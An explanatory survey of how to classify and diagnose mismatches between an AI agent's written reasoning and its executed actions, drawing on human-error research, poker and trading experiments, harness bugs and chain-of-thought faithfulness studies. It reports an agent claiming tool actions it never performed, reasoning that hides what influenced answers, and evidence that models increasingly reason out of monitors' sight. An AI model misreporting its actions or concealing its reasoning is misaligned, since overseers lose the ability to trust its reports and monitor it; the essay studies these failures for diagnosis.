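# Classifying mismatches between an AI agent's stated reasoning and its executed action

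## Slips, lapses and mistakes, and the record an AI agent leaves

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop of taking in information, writing out reasoning in ordinary language, and acting through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a brokerage account. The action usually agrees with the reasoning. A mismatch occurs when it does not, as when the reasoning favours selling but the agent places a buy order, or the reasoning concerns one file but the command moves another. Since the 1970s psychologists have sorted similar-looking human errors into slips, lapses and mistakes, and those classes are a natural first thing to try on an agent.

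An invented stock order shows what a mismatch looks like in a log. It follows the format in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models as stock traders. Every order in that format has a stock, a side (BUY or SELL), a confidence, a short reason and a size.

```
Observation  Holding: 500 shares of stock 0417. Earnings report due tomorrow.
Reasoning    The price could swing sharply after the report. I should
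             reduce the position. Decision: sell 100 shares.
Order        {"stock_id": "0417", "side": "BUY", "shares": 100,
              "confidence": 0.8, "reason": "reduce the position"}
Effect       Holding: 600 shares of stock 0417.
```

The agent wrote that it should hold fewer shares but ended up with more. The benchmark's program for executing orders rejects any that break a position limit, a trading rule or the required format. A well-formed purchase inside the limits would pass those checks whatever its reason field contained.

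Someone reading this log has to decide which of several failures produced it. The model may have decided to sell but written BUY instead of SELL. It may have been following an older plan to buy, in which case its sentences about the earnings report had no effect on the order. Or the harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, reads its output and carries out its actions, may have received SELL and sent BUY. A programmer would have to fix a faulty harness, since changing the agent's trading strategy would not correct it.

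### The agent loop and its log

One pass through the loop has five parts. The *observation* is what the model receives at that step, here the holding and the date of the report. The *stated reasoning*, which researchers also call a rationale or chain of thought, is the text the agent writes before or with an action to work out or justify that action. It ends with the *stated decision*, the action the agent announces, here "sell 100 shares". The *executed action* is the tool call, command, click or order that reaches the environment. The *effect* is the result, here 600 shares in place of 500, which the harness feeds back as part of the next observation.

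Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe the same cycle. At each step the model produces text that revises a plan, takes an action or prepares an answer. The results of any tool call, including error messages, go into the next step. The loop runs until it meets a stop condition, which takes a handful of calls for some agents and thousands of steps for others. They define a full log as one that covers the inputs (instructions, tools, system prompt), everything in the loop, and the final submission with its grading. An investigator may have to piece together the inputs, because the benchmark, the harness and the model provider each contribute some of them.

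An agent's executed actions and their effects are easy to record, but its stated reasoning is often missing. In the market experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), only one of the models, Gemini Large, exposed its reasoning traces. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and so usually lack the agent's chain of thought, which may be sensitive. They want developers to keep activity logs and make them available to investigators on request.

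The record can also omit what the harness did, which can matter more than anything the model wrote. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of two systems in which language models managed real capital, and concludes that the software around the models shaped their behaviour more than the models' reasoning did. In one instance, a slider fixed the leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it) while market volatility varied 5.7-fold, so the model's reasoning could not have set the leverage, however careful it was. A ledger tracing the source of each decision was planned but not yet deployed.

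Even with these gaps, the log of an agent with visible reasoning can include text about the purpose of an act right next to the act. Records of human work rarely include this. In a lecture on human-computer interaction, Johnson (2001) asked whether logs of users' behaviour could distinguish a slip from a mistake, or help to detect lapses at all. The doubt is reasonable, since a list of keystrokes leaves out what the person was trying to do.

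### Reason's three questions

The best-known version of the classes of human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. Many people in safety-critical industries learned the basics of human error from his models and those of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, according to the review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* (2021).

In one of his later books, quoted in Darby's *Error Messages* (2014), Reason defines an error as an occasion on which a planned sequence of mental or physical activities misses its goal for reasons other than chance. A pedestrian who fails to cross the street because a piece of space debris falls on him has made no error. Chance can also hide a bad action, as when a golfer slices the ball and it bounces off a tree onto the green. By this definition, the trading agent made no error if the harness reversed a correct SELL. If the agent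 produced the wrong side itself, the order is still an error even if the stock jumps the next morning and the extra 100 shares make money.

Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by asking three questions in order:

1. Was there a prior intention to act? If there was none, the movement was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If they did not, the person made a slip or a lapse.
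3. Did the actions achieve the desired outcome? If they went as planned and still fell short, the plan was inadequate, and the person made a mistake.

The second question does not separate slips from lapses. They differ in the stage at which the action went wrong, and Reason lists four stages. A person formulates a plan, usually keeps the intention in memory until the right time and place (intention storage), and then executes it, checking now and then that things are going as they should (monitoring). A mistake arises in formulating the plan. In a lapse, the person forgets an intention, step or fact before acting on it. In a slip, the person remembers the right intention but does something different. Poor monitoring lets any of these errors go unnoticed.

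Omissions show why the stages are necessary. A person who leaves out a step may never have planned it, may have forgotten it, may have skipped it in the middle of a familiar sequence, or may have missed the gap when checking, so the missing step alone does not show whether the error was a slip, a lapse or a mistake. Because omissions can arise in so many ways, Reason predicts that they are the most common type of error, and he reports that they are. Ezell and colleagues use similar stages for agents, with errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. They trace these errors to the agent's design and the circumstances in which it worked.

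Reason illustrates the classes with four cases from medicine. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has made a lapse. A physician who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake. So has a junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they do not know kidney disease requires one.

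Each of these classifications depends on what led to the act, which the act alone does not show. If the first physician had believed 5 milligrams was the proper dose, the same prescription would have been a mistake. A nurse who was late because another patient needed help first did not forget anything, so the delay would not be a lapse.

A violation, unlike the three classes of error, is a deliberate departure from a rule the actor knows. The UK's Health and Safety Executive makes this its main distinction, separating unintentional errors from intentional violations. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* applies that scheme to 55 chemical accidents in South Korea between 2010 and 2017 and attributes 41 of them to human failure. According to Darby, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led Reason to study violations. A slip at the start of the test left the reactor running at too low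 a power. The operators could not bring it back up to the planned 20 percent, but they continued the test in violation of safe operating procedures. To explain why they continued, Reason had to look beyond information processing to motives and institutions. People break rules to save time, for excitement, or because the rule is impractical.

The damage an error does doesn't show what class of error it is. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster causes mild embarrassment, and the operator's slip at Chernobyl was psychologically the same sort of event. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a fatal act must result from a monumental blunder. An agent that loses a large sum on one order may have made an error as ordinary as mistyping a file name.

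### Skills, rules and knowledge

Mistakes divide further, based on a distinction in Rasmussen (1983). *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, which is about the staff of large automated plants, distinguishes three levels at which people control what they do. At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and smooth, automatic patterns of movement carry it out without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule-based level, the person is in a familiar work situation and follows a stored rule or procedure, which may come from experience, a colleague or something like a cookbook recipe. At the knowledge-based level, no rule is available, so the person has to state the goal explicitly, devise possible plans, and test them against the goal by trial and error or by reasoning from a mental model of how the system works.

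The levels interact, and Rasmussen admits that the boundary between skill and rule is not distinct. He also shows how hard it can be to move up from rules to knowledge. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the operators faced a plant state that no written procedure covered. One of them later told Congress that they had still been trying to work out which procedure to follow.

Darby quotes Reason as saying that he used the framework to distinguish skill-based slips, rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes. Slips happen while the person is unaware of any problem. Both kinds of mistake begin once the person has noticed a problem and is trying to solve it, using a ready-made solution in the rule-based case and working without one in the knowledge-based case.

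In Reason's account, a rule-based mistake can take three forms. A person may misapply a good rule, as when a doctor diagnoses flu during a flu epidemic in a feverish child who has meningitis. A person may apply a bad rule, like the technician before the Clapham rail disaster who habitually bent old wires back and left them in place. Or a person may fail to apply a good rule, which Reason says can be both an error and a violation. Knowledge-based mistakes occur in novel situations, where people have no rules left to apply and must improvise. In the medical cases, the physician with the wrong formula made a rule-based mistake, and the junior doctor who did not know about the kidney disease made a knowledge-based one.

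Rasmussen notes that people can report the rules they follow at the rule-based level, but at the skill-based level they cannot describe how they control their actions or what information they use. This matters for written reasoning because even a sincere human account of an action can be good evidence at the rule-based level but close to worthless at the skill-based level.

### How a right intention produces a wrong act

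Slips, in which someone intends the right action but does something else, are harder to explain than mistakes, in which a bad plan leads to a bad result. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) drew on about 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from Norman's own collection, to propose a mechanism for slips.

In Norman's theory, schemas, which are organised units of memory, control skilled action. The intention is the parent schema, and it activates child schemas for the parts of the action. A child schema takes effect when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough. If it is highly active, even a fairly poor match can trigger it. Norman's example is a drive from the university to the fish store. The route is almost the same as the route home, so the driver specifies it as a deviation from the usual drive, with a schema for the turn-off. If that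 schema is not active enough when the car reaches the turn, the habitual route takes over and the driver goes home instead.

Slips can therefore arise at three stages. The intention may be faulty because the person has misread the situation or described the act too loosely, as when someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening. Activation may go wrong, as in the fish-store case, or when somebody stands in front of an open refrigerator wondering why. Triggering may also fail, as when a runner who was counting steps, and had planned to greet a woman on the path, answered her "Good morning" with "Thirty-three". Norman calls all of these slips, but in Reason's terms the refrigerator case is a lapse, because the person has forgotten what they intended to do. From here on, "slip" has Reason's narrower sense. The finer subtypes matter mainly for recognising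 errors such as sign flips, where an action has the right object but the opposite direction from the one intended.

Reason proposes a single principle, under-specification, to explain the form of nearly all these errors. Inattention, forgetting, incomplete knowledge or ambiguous evidence can leave the mental processes needed for correct performance incompletely specified. The mind then defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. He estimates that about 40 percent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, killing six people, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The principle also predicts which error will occur. When people answer a string of riddles whose answers are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", and are then asked what the white of an egg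 is called, most say "yolk".

Under-specification is a claim about human minds, and experiments are needed to show whether an AI agent given an incomplete instruction will fall back on the most common action. The idea has some appeal for language models because they learn from the frequency of patterns in text, but that similarity is not evidence that agents behave this way.

### A different remedy for each class

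Norman collected slips to build a theory of action, and Reason says he first favoured a classification by intention because he was studying the mental processes behind error. The classes have a more practical use in safety work because each calls for a different remedy. The physician who wrote 5 for 0.5 already knows the dose, so a course in pharmacology wouldn't help, but a pharmacy system that flags tenfold doses might catch the prescription. The junior doctor does need the course. People use lists and notes to guard against forgotten intentions. For violations, Reason doubts that tougher punishment achieves much and prefers workable procedures that describe the quickest way to do the job.

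Sometimes the right remedy is to change something other than the person who erred. British studies of trains passing red signals found that a large share of the cases occurred at a few signals. Reason infers that badly placed or hard-to-see signals contributed more to the problem than careless drivers did.

The same holds for the trading agent. A check that compares the side of each order with its stated reason would stop the invented purchase, but it would not stop a sale by an agent that misjudged the earnings report and decided to sell when it should have held.

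### An intention apart from the act

These classes all assume that a person's intention can be identified separately from the act. In a slip, the person does something other than what they intended; in a lapse, they forget what they intended; in a mistake, they do what they intended, but the intention was misguided; and in a violation, they intend to break the rule. If the act were the only evidence of the intention, every act would match its intention and nothing could be classified as a slip.

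Norman writes, "Here I start with intentions as given," and leaves errors of decision-making out of his account. He could take intentions as given because he could ask people what they had intended. For his own collection, he used only slips recorded immediately afterwards by an observer or the person who made them, and he tried to include what that person had been thinking at the time.

Even a known intention can be checked against an act only if the two are comparable. Norman observes that a driver's intention is "drive home" while the act is moving one hand down and the other up on the steering wheel, and that nobody can match the two without the steps in between. He also describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but kept saying "window" through several rounds of confusion. The driver presumably missed the error because they were monitoring their pronunciation, which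 was correct.

Whether a buy order conflicts with the stated aim to "reduce the position" depends on what the agent holds. Buying more shares increases the position of an agent that owns 500, but reduces the position of an agent that has borrowed shares and sold them (a short position). The reasoning and the order could be identical in both cases, so a reader would need the observation to tell whether they conflict.

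The obvious candidate for an agent's intention is its stated decision, or the reasoning that leads up to it, but whether either should count as the intention is an open question. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* treats its traders' reasoning traces as only suggestive, because a trace may not faithfully reflect the computation behind a decision. If the words "reduce the position" had no part in producing the BUY order, we can't use the log to answer Reason's second question, whether the action went as planned.

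## Locating the break between reasoning, decision and action

Many apparent mismatches between an agent's stated reasoning and its action come from the software that parses the agent's text or executes its commands. An investigator therefore has to confirm that a mismatch is real, and find where the reasoning and the action diverge, before asking whether the reasoning helped produce the action.

A break can occur between the reasoning and the stated decision, or between the stated decision and the executed action. In the invented stock order, the agent reasoned that it should hold fewer shares, decided to sell 100, and bought 100. The decision follows from the reasoning, so the break lies between decision and action. If the agent had instead voiced the same worries about the earnings report, written "Decision: buy 100 shares" and bought them, the break would lie between reasoning and decision.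 Both logs end with 600 shares, and comparing only the reasoning with the order would show the same contradiction in each.

### A poker table with a reference action

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured the two links separately in simulated Texas Hold'em poker. Poker suits the purpose because a program can compute a reasonable action for every decision, which nobody can do for a negotiation. In each run, the same language model played all four seats, with different instructions for each. Stacks were reset to 10,000 chips at the start of each hand, so losses in one hand did not affect the next.

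The reference action depends on two numbers. *Equity* is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand. *Pot odds* are the cost of calling (matching the current bet) divided by the size of the pot once the call is in it. A call of 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167, and a player who wins more often than that makes money by calling. For each decision, the simulator estimated the equity from 500 random completions of the hand and applied a fixed rule:

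- fold if equity is below the pot odds;
- raise if equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05;
- call if it falls in between.

Wang uses this as the same standard for every agent and does not claim it is the best way to play, since an exact solution for several players is infeasible to compute at this scale.

One seat had instructions to think step by step, write a line beginning with DECISION, and then give the action in JSON, which the simulator executed. The other three seats gave only the JSON. One of them had minimal instructions, one had a "tight-aggressive" playing style to imitate, and one had the rule itself. Wang also ran a diagnostic prompt that required four labelled lines before the JSON: EQUITY, POT_ODDS, RULE and DECISION. Comparing DECISION with the JSON tests whether the action followed from the decision, and comparing DECISION with the three lines above it tests whether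 the decision followed from the reasoning.

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The first two reasoned in text because the prompt asked them to, while DeepSeek-Reasoner's developers trained it to reason at length before answering. Each model played 200 hands in the main comparison.

### From decision to action

Wang extracted the stated decisions in two ways. The first used a prose parser, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the decision. The second used an explicit DECISION line. Haiku's action contradicted its decision in 26.4% of cases with the parser and 0.7% with the DECISION line. For Flash-Lite, the rates were 22.0% and 1.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate with the DECISION line was 1.4%, over 1,261 decisions.

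Nearly all the contradictions in the higher figures came from the parser. An agent that weighs its options in prose mentions actions it is not going to take, as in Wang's example, "I could call here, but raising is stronger," so a program that looks for the last matching phrase will often pick up a rejected option. The parser also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's, so its rates describe only the responses that contained one of its phrases. It did worse on longer reasoning. In the first version of the paper, which used a different DeepSeek model with very wordy reasoning, the parser found a decision in 44% of responses and counted a third of those as contradictions, while the explicit line showed none.

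Researchers can use a language model instead of a phrase search to classify reasoning text, but the result still depends on the classifier. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which an outside influence had affected a model's answer, and measured how often the model's reasoning acknowledged that influence. A phrase search gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding language-model judges to the phrase search raised it to 82.6%, and a separate judge with a stricter standard gave 69.7%. For one model, the classifiers differed by 30.6 percentage points. Acknowledging an influence is different from acting on a decision, but inferring either from free text presents the same difficulty.

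Wang's low mismatch rates show that a poker agent can follow its stated decision almost perfectly when the step from decision to action is short, but they do not give a rate for agents in general. In Wang's setup, the DECISION line comes immediately before the JSON, so the agent only has to repeat a word it has just written. An agent that must turn "open the second invoice" into a pair of screen coordinates has more room to go wrong. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) reports that execution gaps dominate even in strong models when agents operate mobile phones.

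### From reasoning to decision

The link from reasoning to decision was weaker. Wang looked at the decisions that departed from the reference action and used the four labelled lines to sort the interpretable ones by source of error. In some, the agent's estimate of its equity was badly wrong. Others were borderline, with equity close to a threshold. In the rest, the agent announced a different action from the one that followed from its own numbers and the rule on its RULE line, which Wang calls rule misapplication.

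The mix of errors depended on the model. Rule misapplication accounted for 33.4% of Haiku's interpretable errors, and the rest were split roughly evenly between bad estimates and borderline cases. Of DeepSeek-Reasoner's 466 errors, only 8.4% were rule misapplications, while 51.5% were bad estimates and 40.1% were borderline cases. Among all fully parsed decisions, including correct ones, the misapplication rate was 11.3% for Haiku and 3.1% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The comparison is a little uneven because DeepSeek-Reasoner sometimes stopped before writing the labelled lines, so Wang could parse only 62% of its responses, compared with 95% of Haiku's. Wang argues that the missing responses are unlikely to account for so large a difference.

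In one logged hand, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule calls for a raise whenever equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05, which here means equity above 0.217. The agent's estimate was about 0.2 above that threshold, so the case was not borderline, yet it chose a more cautious action than raising. This is a break between reasoning and decision even if the estimate was inaccurate, because the comparison uses only what the agent wrote. If the JSON repeats the announced action, a check of decision against action will miss the mismatch.

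The first version of the paper printed a similar hand, with pot odds of 0.25, and the agent's explanation. The agent correctly calculated the threshold of 0.30, then judged that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it and called.

Of Haiku's misapplications, 99.5% erred toward caution. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause, because an agent that could not compare two decimals should err in both directions. Wang attributes the pattern to hedging, in which a qualitative remark about a weak-looking hand overrides the calculation. To test this, Wang changed the prompt to tell the agent to apply the rule mechanically, leave out caveats about the quality of the hand or its position at the table, and raise whenever the numbers supported it. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Hedging that an instruction can suppress therefore explains about half of them, and the other half persisted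 despite the instruction.

However, these agents did not choose the rule. The diagnostic prompt included its full text and an instruction to reproduce it, so the RULE line is weak evidence of what an agent considered good play. A competent player might hesitate to raise with a 42% chance of winning. Whether the agent agreed with the rule affects how to classify the error, which the later section on mistakes discusses, but it doesn't change where the break occurs.

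Giving an agent the rule did not reliably make it follow it. Haiku matched the reference action in 54.6% of decisions in the seat with the rule and in 61.0% in the step-by-step seat. Flash-Lite had its lowest rate with the rule, at 49.3%. DeepSeek-Reasoner had its highest with the rule, at 59.9%, although the differences between its four seats were within the range of chance. Wang concludes that Haiku's difficulty was in applying the rule, since it had been given the rule. But the seat with the rule had to answer in JSON alone, so Haiku and Flash-Lite had no space to write out the calculation, which is another possible reason for their difficulty.

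The first version of this study attributed 65% of interpretable errors to misapplication and treated it as the dominant failure. The revised version, which is the source of the figures above, reports about half that share for Haiku and no longer describes any single failure as dominant.

### Faults in the harness

A language model acts on the world through a harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's output at step *t*, *y*ₜ, from the executed action, *a*ₜ, and assigns everything between them to the harness. In this account, the harness builds prompts, carries out actions, stores memory, and enforces permissions and budgets. One output may lead to several actions or to none. A mismatch between decision and action can therefore arise at two points. The model may write a tool call that differs from its decision, or the harness may execute something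 other than that call.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 bug reports from four agent projects and found 255 failures that depended on both a particular model output and how the harness handled it. In one report, an agent in Google's Gemini-CLI wrote a valid commit message (the note saved with a code change) that had some words in backticks. The harness passed the message through a command shell, which treats backticked text as a command to run, and those words were missing from the saved message. The harness, not the model, caused this mismatch between the agent's text and the saved message.

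Other harnesses failed more visibly. An agent built with CrewAI called a tool for asking a coworker questions but left out the coworker's name. The harness filled the gap with None, Python's empty value, and the tool returned an error message. The model and the harness both contributed to this failure. The most common symptom in the collection, however, was the silent error (108 of the 255 cases), in which the agent seems to run normally and no warning appears.

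Sometimes an agent describes an action that does not appear in the log. Either the harness discarded a call the model made, or the model described a call it never made. Chen and colleagues include an example of the second from OpenAI's Codex. The agent reported that it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

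vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents calls that the software lost. An engineer was running the model Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and a benchmark that should have produced more than 1,200 tool calls yielded only 218 that vLLM could parse. Two of the causes lay in the prompt. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its turn, and it turned empty messages into a list whose literal text ended up in the prompt. The third cause was a parser that expected every call to have an identifier with a full stop in it. When the model wrote "search:2", the parser failed and threw away an otherwise valid call. The engineer found this fault by reading the raw output. After the repairs, the number of successful calls rose more than fourfold. Over 300 calls still failed validation, and some of these were the model's own errors, such as calling a tool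 that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available.

When an agent uses a mouse, a scaling fault can look like a wrong-target error, in which the agent applies the right kind of action to the wrong object. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) explains that the model gives click coordinates for the display size the developer declares, and the harness must convert them to the real screen. Suppose the screen is 2,560 by 1,440 pixels and the harness sends the model a half-size screenshot. The model sees the Submit button at (600, 400) and returns those coordinates, which the harness should convert to (1200, 800). If the harness skips the conversion, it clicks at (600, 400) on the full screen, possibly on a different button. A consistent offset in one direction over many clicks suggests a scaling fault, whereas a click on an entirely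 different element more likely comes from an ambiguous instruction or from two elements that look alike.

The harness can also remove reasoning that an investigator assumes the model still had. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in this change that cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had chosen to, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An action from such a session might contradict a plan from ten minutes earlier because the plan was no longer in the model's input.

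Output limits cause a simpler kind of fault. A model that reaches its maximum output length stops there, and this can happen halfway through a tool call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to check the recorded stop reason and retry an incomplete call with a higher limit. Without that check, a log may show a firm decision followed by only part of a tool call, or by no call at all.

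### Actions drawn separately from the rationale

Some experiments produce mismatches by design. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied groups of agents, usually twelve, that sorted security alerts. All ran on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each agent either escalated an alert for human review or dismissed it, and gave a short one-sentence reason. The researchers planted agents that always dismissed alerts and measured how far the honest agents followed them.

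For this purpose they wanted both an agent's answer and the probability that it would dismiss an alert. They took the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers at the point where the answer began, rescaled them to add up to one, applied a temperature of 0.7, and drew the action at random using the resulting probabilities. The answer and reason in the model's text did not affect the action.

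Suppose the model gives dismissal a probability of 60% and writes a reason for dismissing. The temperature adjustment raises the probability to about 64%, so about 36% of draws will produce an escalation that contradicts the written reason. If the model starts at 95%, the adjusted probability is 98.5%, and only 1.5% of draws contradict the reason. Close calls therefore generate most of the mismatches, even if the written reason always supports the option the model rates as more likely.

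In the study arm where agents could read each other's reasons, the drawn action differed from the argued one in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions by honest agents. In the arm where reasons were hidden, the rate was 3.3% of 51,482. Magistrali and Shani treat these disagreements as a consequence of their method. They did not design the two arms to compare these rates, so the gap is no evidence that agents contradict themselves more when others can read their reasons. A reader who had the raw records but not the description of the method could easily conclude that more than a quarter of the decisions in the first arm went against the agent's own argument.

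The same procedure can hide a disagreement between reason and action. Magistrali and Shani discarded every reason that contradicted the drawn action. In the arm with visible reasons, they replaced some of them by asking the model to justify the drawn action. In that arm, 11.0% of decisions had a rewritten reason and another 16.2% had no reason. The model wrote each rewritten reason to fit the action, so the agreement between them is not evidence of how the action came about.

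### A checklist for ruling out false mismatches

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines an action mismatch as an executed action that contradicts, or fails to align with, the intent in the reasoning step immediately before it. Its test has three criteria, which are whether the type of action fits the intent, whether the tool suits the task, and whether the action advances the task. The third is best left out when the aim is to locate a break, since an agent can do exactly what it decided to do without advancing the task.

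1. **Find the stated decision.** Use a labelled line if the agent wrote one. Otherwise, have a person read the whole passage, ignore options that the agent considered and rejected, and record "no clear decision" where that is the honest answer.
2. **Make the decision and the action comparable.** Use the observation from the same step. For a trade, that means the agent's current holdings. For a click, mark the coordinates on the screenshot that the model received.
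3. **Compare the model's raw output with the executed action.** If the model wrote SELL and the brokerage received BUY, the harness is at fault and the human error classes do not apply to the agent. If the raw output contains no call at all, the model narrated an action without attempting it.
4. **Look for truncation and default actions.** Check why the model stopped. Check also what the harness does with a response it cannot read: Magistrali and Shani's software, for instance, chose an action at random and flagged the case. Exclude such actions from any count of mismatches.
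5. **Establish when the rationale was written and how the action was chosen.** Set the case aside if the experimenters drew the action separately or if the model wrote the rationale afterwards.
6. **Reconstruct the model's input at that step.** Earlier reasoning may still be visible to the user after the harness has deleted it or reduced it to a summary.
7. **Rerun the step with one component changed.** Zhang and colleagues recommend crossed comparisons, which hold the model fixed while the harness changes and then hold the harness fixed while the model changes. Several runs of each combination are necessary, because a model's output can vary between identical runs. One swap may also mislead: in their tests of four harnesses, the ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model, so a failure can belong to a particular pairing.
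8. **Assign the break to a link.** Ask whether the decision follows from the reasoning and, separately, whether the model's tool call matches the decision. Record both answers, since a single case can fail at both links, and an agent that wrongly decides to buy and then sells by accident may end up with the right order.

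## Testing whether the written reasoning guided the action

Suppose the trading agent's raw output confirms that the model itself wrote BUY after writing "sell 100 shares" in its reasoning. The order is a slip only if the agent was trying to sell, and the log alone can't establish that.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes two grocery lists that help with this problem. A shopper fills a basket from one list, while a detective follows and writes down whatever goes into the basket. The two lists may be identical, but they differ in what counts as an error. If both lists have coffee on them but the basket contains tea, the shopper picked the wrong item, whereas the detective recorded the wrong item and should correct the list. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

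An agent's stated reasoning could resemble the shopper's list or the detective's. If the agent acts from its reasoning, as the shopper does from the shopping list, the BUY order is an error of execution. If something else produces the order and the reasoning is only a plausible account of it, the account is wrong and the order is not a failed attempt to sell. Reasoning can come before an action without guiding it, just as a detective who knew the shopper's habits could write "coffee" before the shopper reached the shelf.

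Anscombe distinguishes expressing an intention from making a prediction. According to the encyclopedia, a statement about one's own future action expresses an intention if the question "Why?" applies to it. This test doesn't help much with an AI agent, because a language model can produce an answer to "Why?" whatever caused the action. An investigator has to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

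### Evidence from altered reasoning and hidden hints

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the action. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. In a typical example from *Thought Branches* (2025), a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question shifts the model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions the hint.

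In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning itself. They collected 100 samples of reasoning per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each sample short after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. On three of the eight sets, the model's answers with full reasoning and with no reasoning differed less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, they differed more than 60% of the time.

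The researchers also inserted errors into the model's written reasoning. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population with at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, the nearest option below. The question still contained the correct figure, so the model relied on the altered reasoning.

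The model generally relied more on its written reasoning for tasks where reasoning improved its accuracy. Its accuracy on AQuA rose from 28% without reasoning to 43% with it, while on the easiest science questions it scored 96% with or without it. Accuracy gains don't fully explain this reliance, because reasoning changed many answers on a set of logic questions but barely improved accuracy. Lanham and colleagues also found that the reasoning of larger, more capable models was less faithful on most of the tasks, which fits the idea that a model relies less on written steps when it can answer without them.

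Current models can do a great deal without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on those tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

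In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) link the ability to reason without writing it down to the early training in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, are also better at this unwritten reasoning, and some architectural changes add to the effect. They describe their measures as imperfect proxies for how well a monitor could follow a model's reasoning. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the same correlation in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

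A model that can solve a problem without writing may still use what it writes. But choosing between BUY and SELL takes far less work than solving a 40-minute problem, so an investigator can't conclude from the task's difficulty that the trading agent relied on its three sentences. That inference is stronger when the action depends on a long calculation.

Studies with hints on newer models report widely varying rates of acknowledgment. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, acknowledged hints in 39% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model. The rate depends on the classifier, as in the comparison of three classifiers described earlier, so the higher figure does not necessarily reflect an improvement.

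The rate also depends on which text the classifier reads. Many reasoning models write a long passage of "thinking" and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models with publicly available weights had followed a misleading hint. Anyone reading only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the thinking acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of all the cases, neither text acknowledged it. The "reason" field in the trading agent's order is part of the answer, so an investigator who has only that field should not assume it matches the thinking.

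The investigator also can't rely on asking the agent afterwards, as Norman asked people about their slips. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted instructions into models' thinking to leave an expected item out of an answer, along with a reason for doing so. In one example, the instruction was to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted the name. As the title indicates, the insertions affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. The thinking can therefore guide an answer even when the model's later explanation of that answer is unreliable.

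Written reasoning can also be invalid when the answer is correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that many correct answers to grade-school math problems came with invalid reasoning, more often on harder problems. Nobody had given these models a hint or a motive to conceal anything. If the written steps do not lead to the answer, at least part of the process that produced it is missing from those steps.

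### The belief-action gap in a grid world

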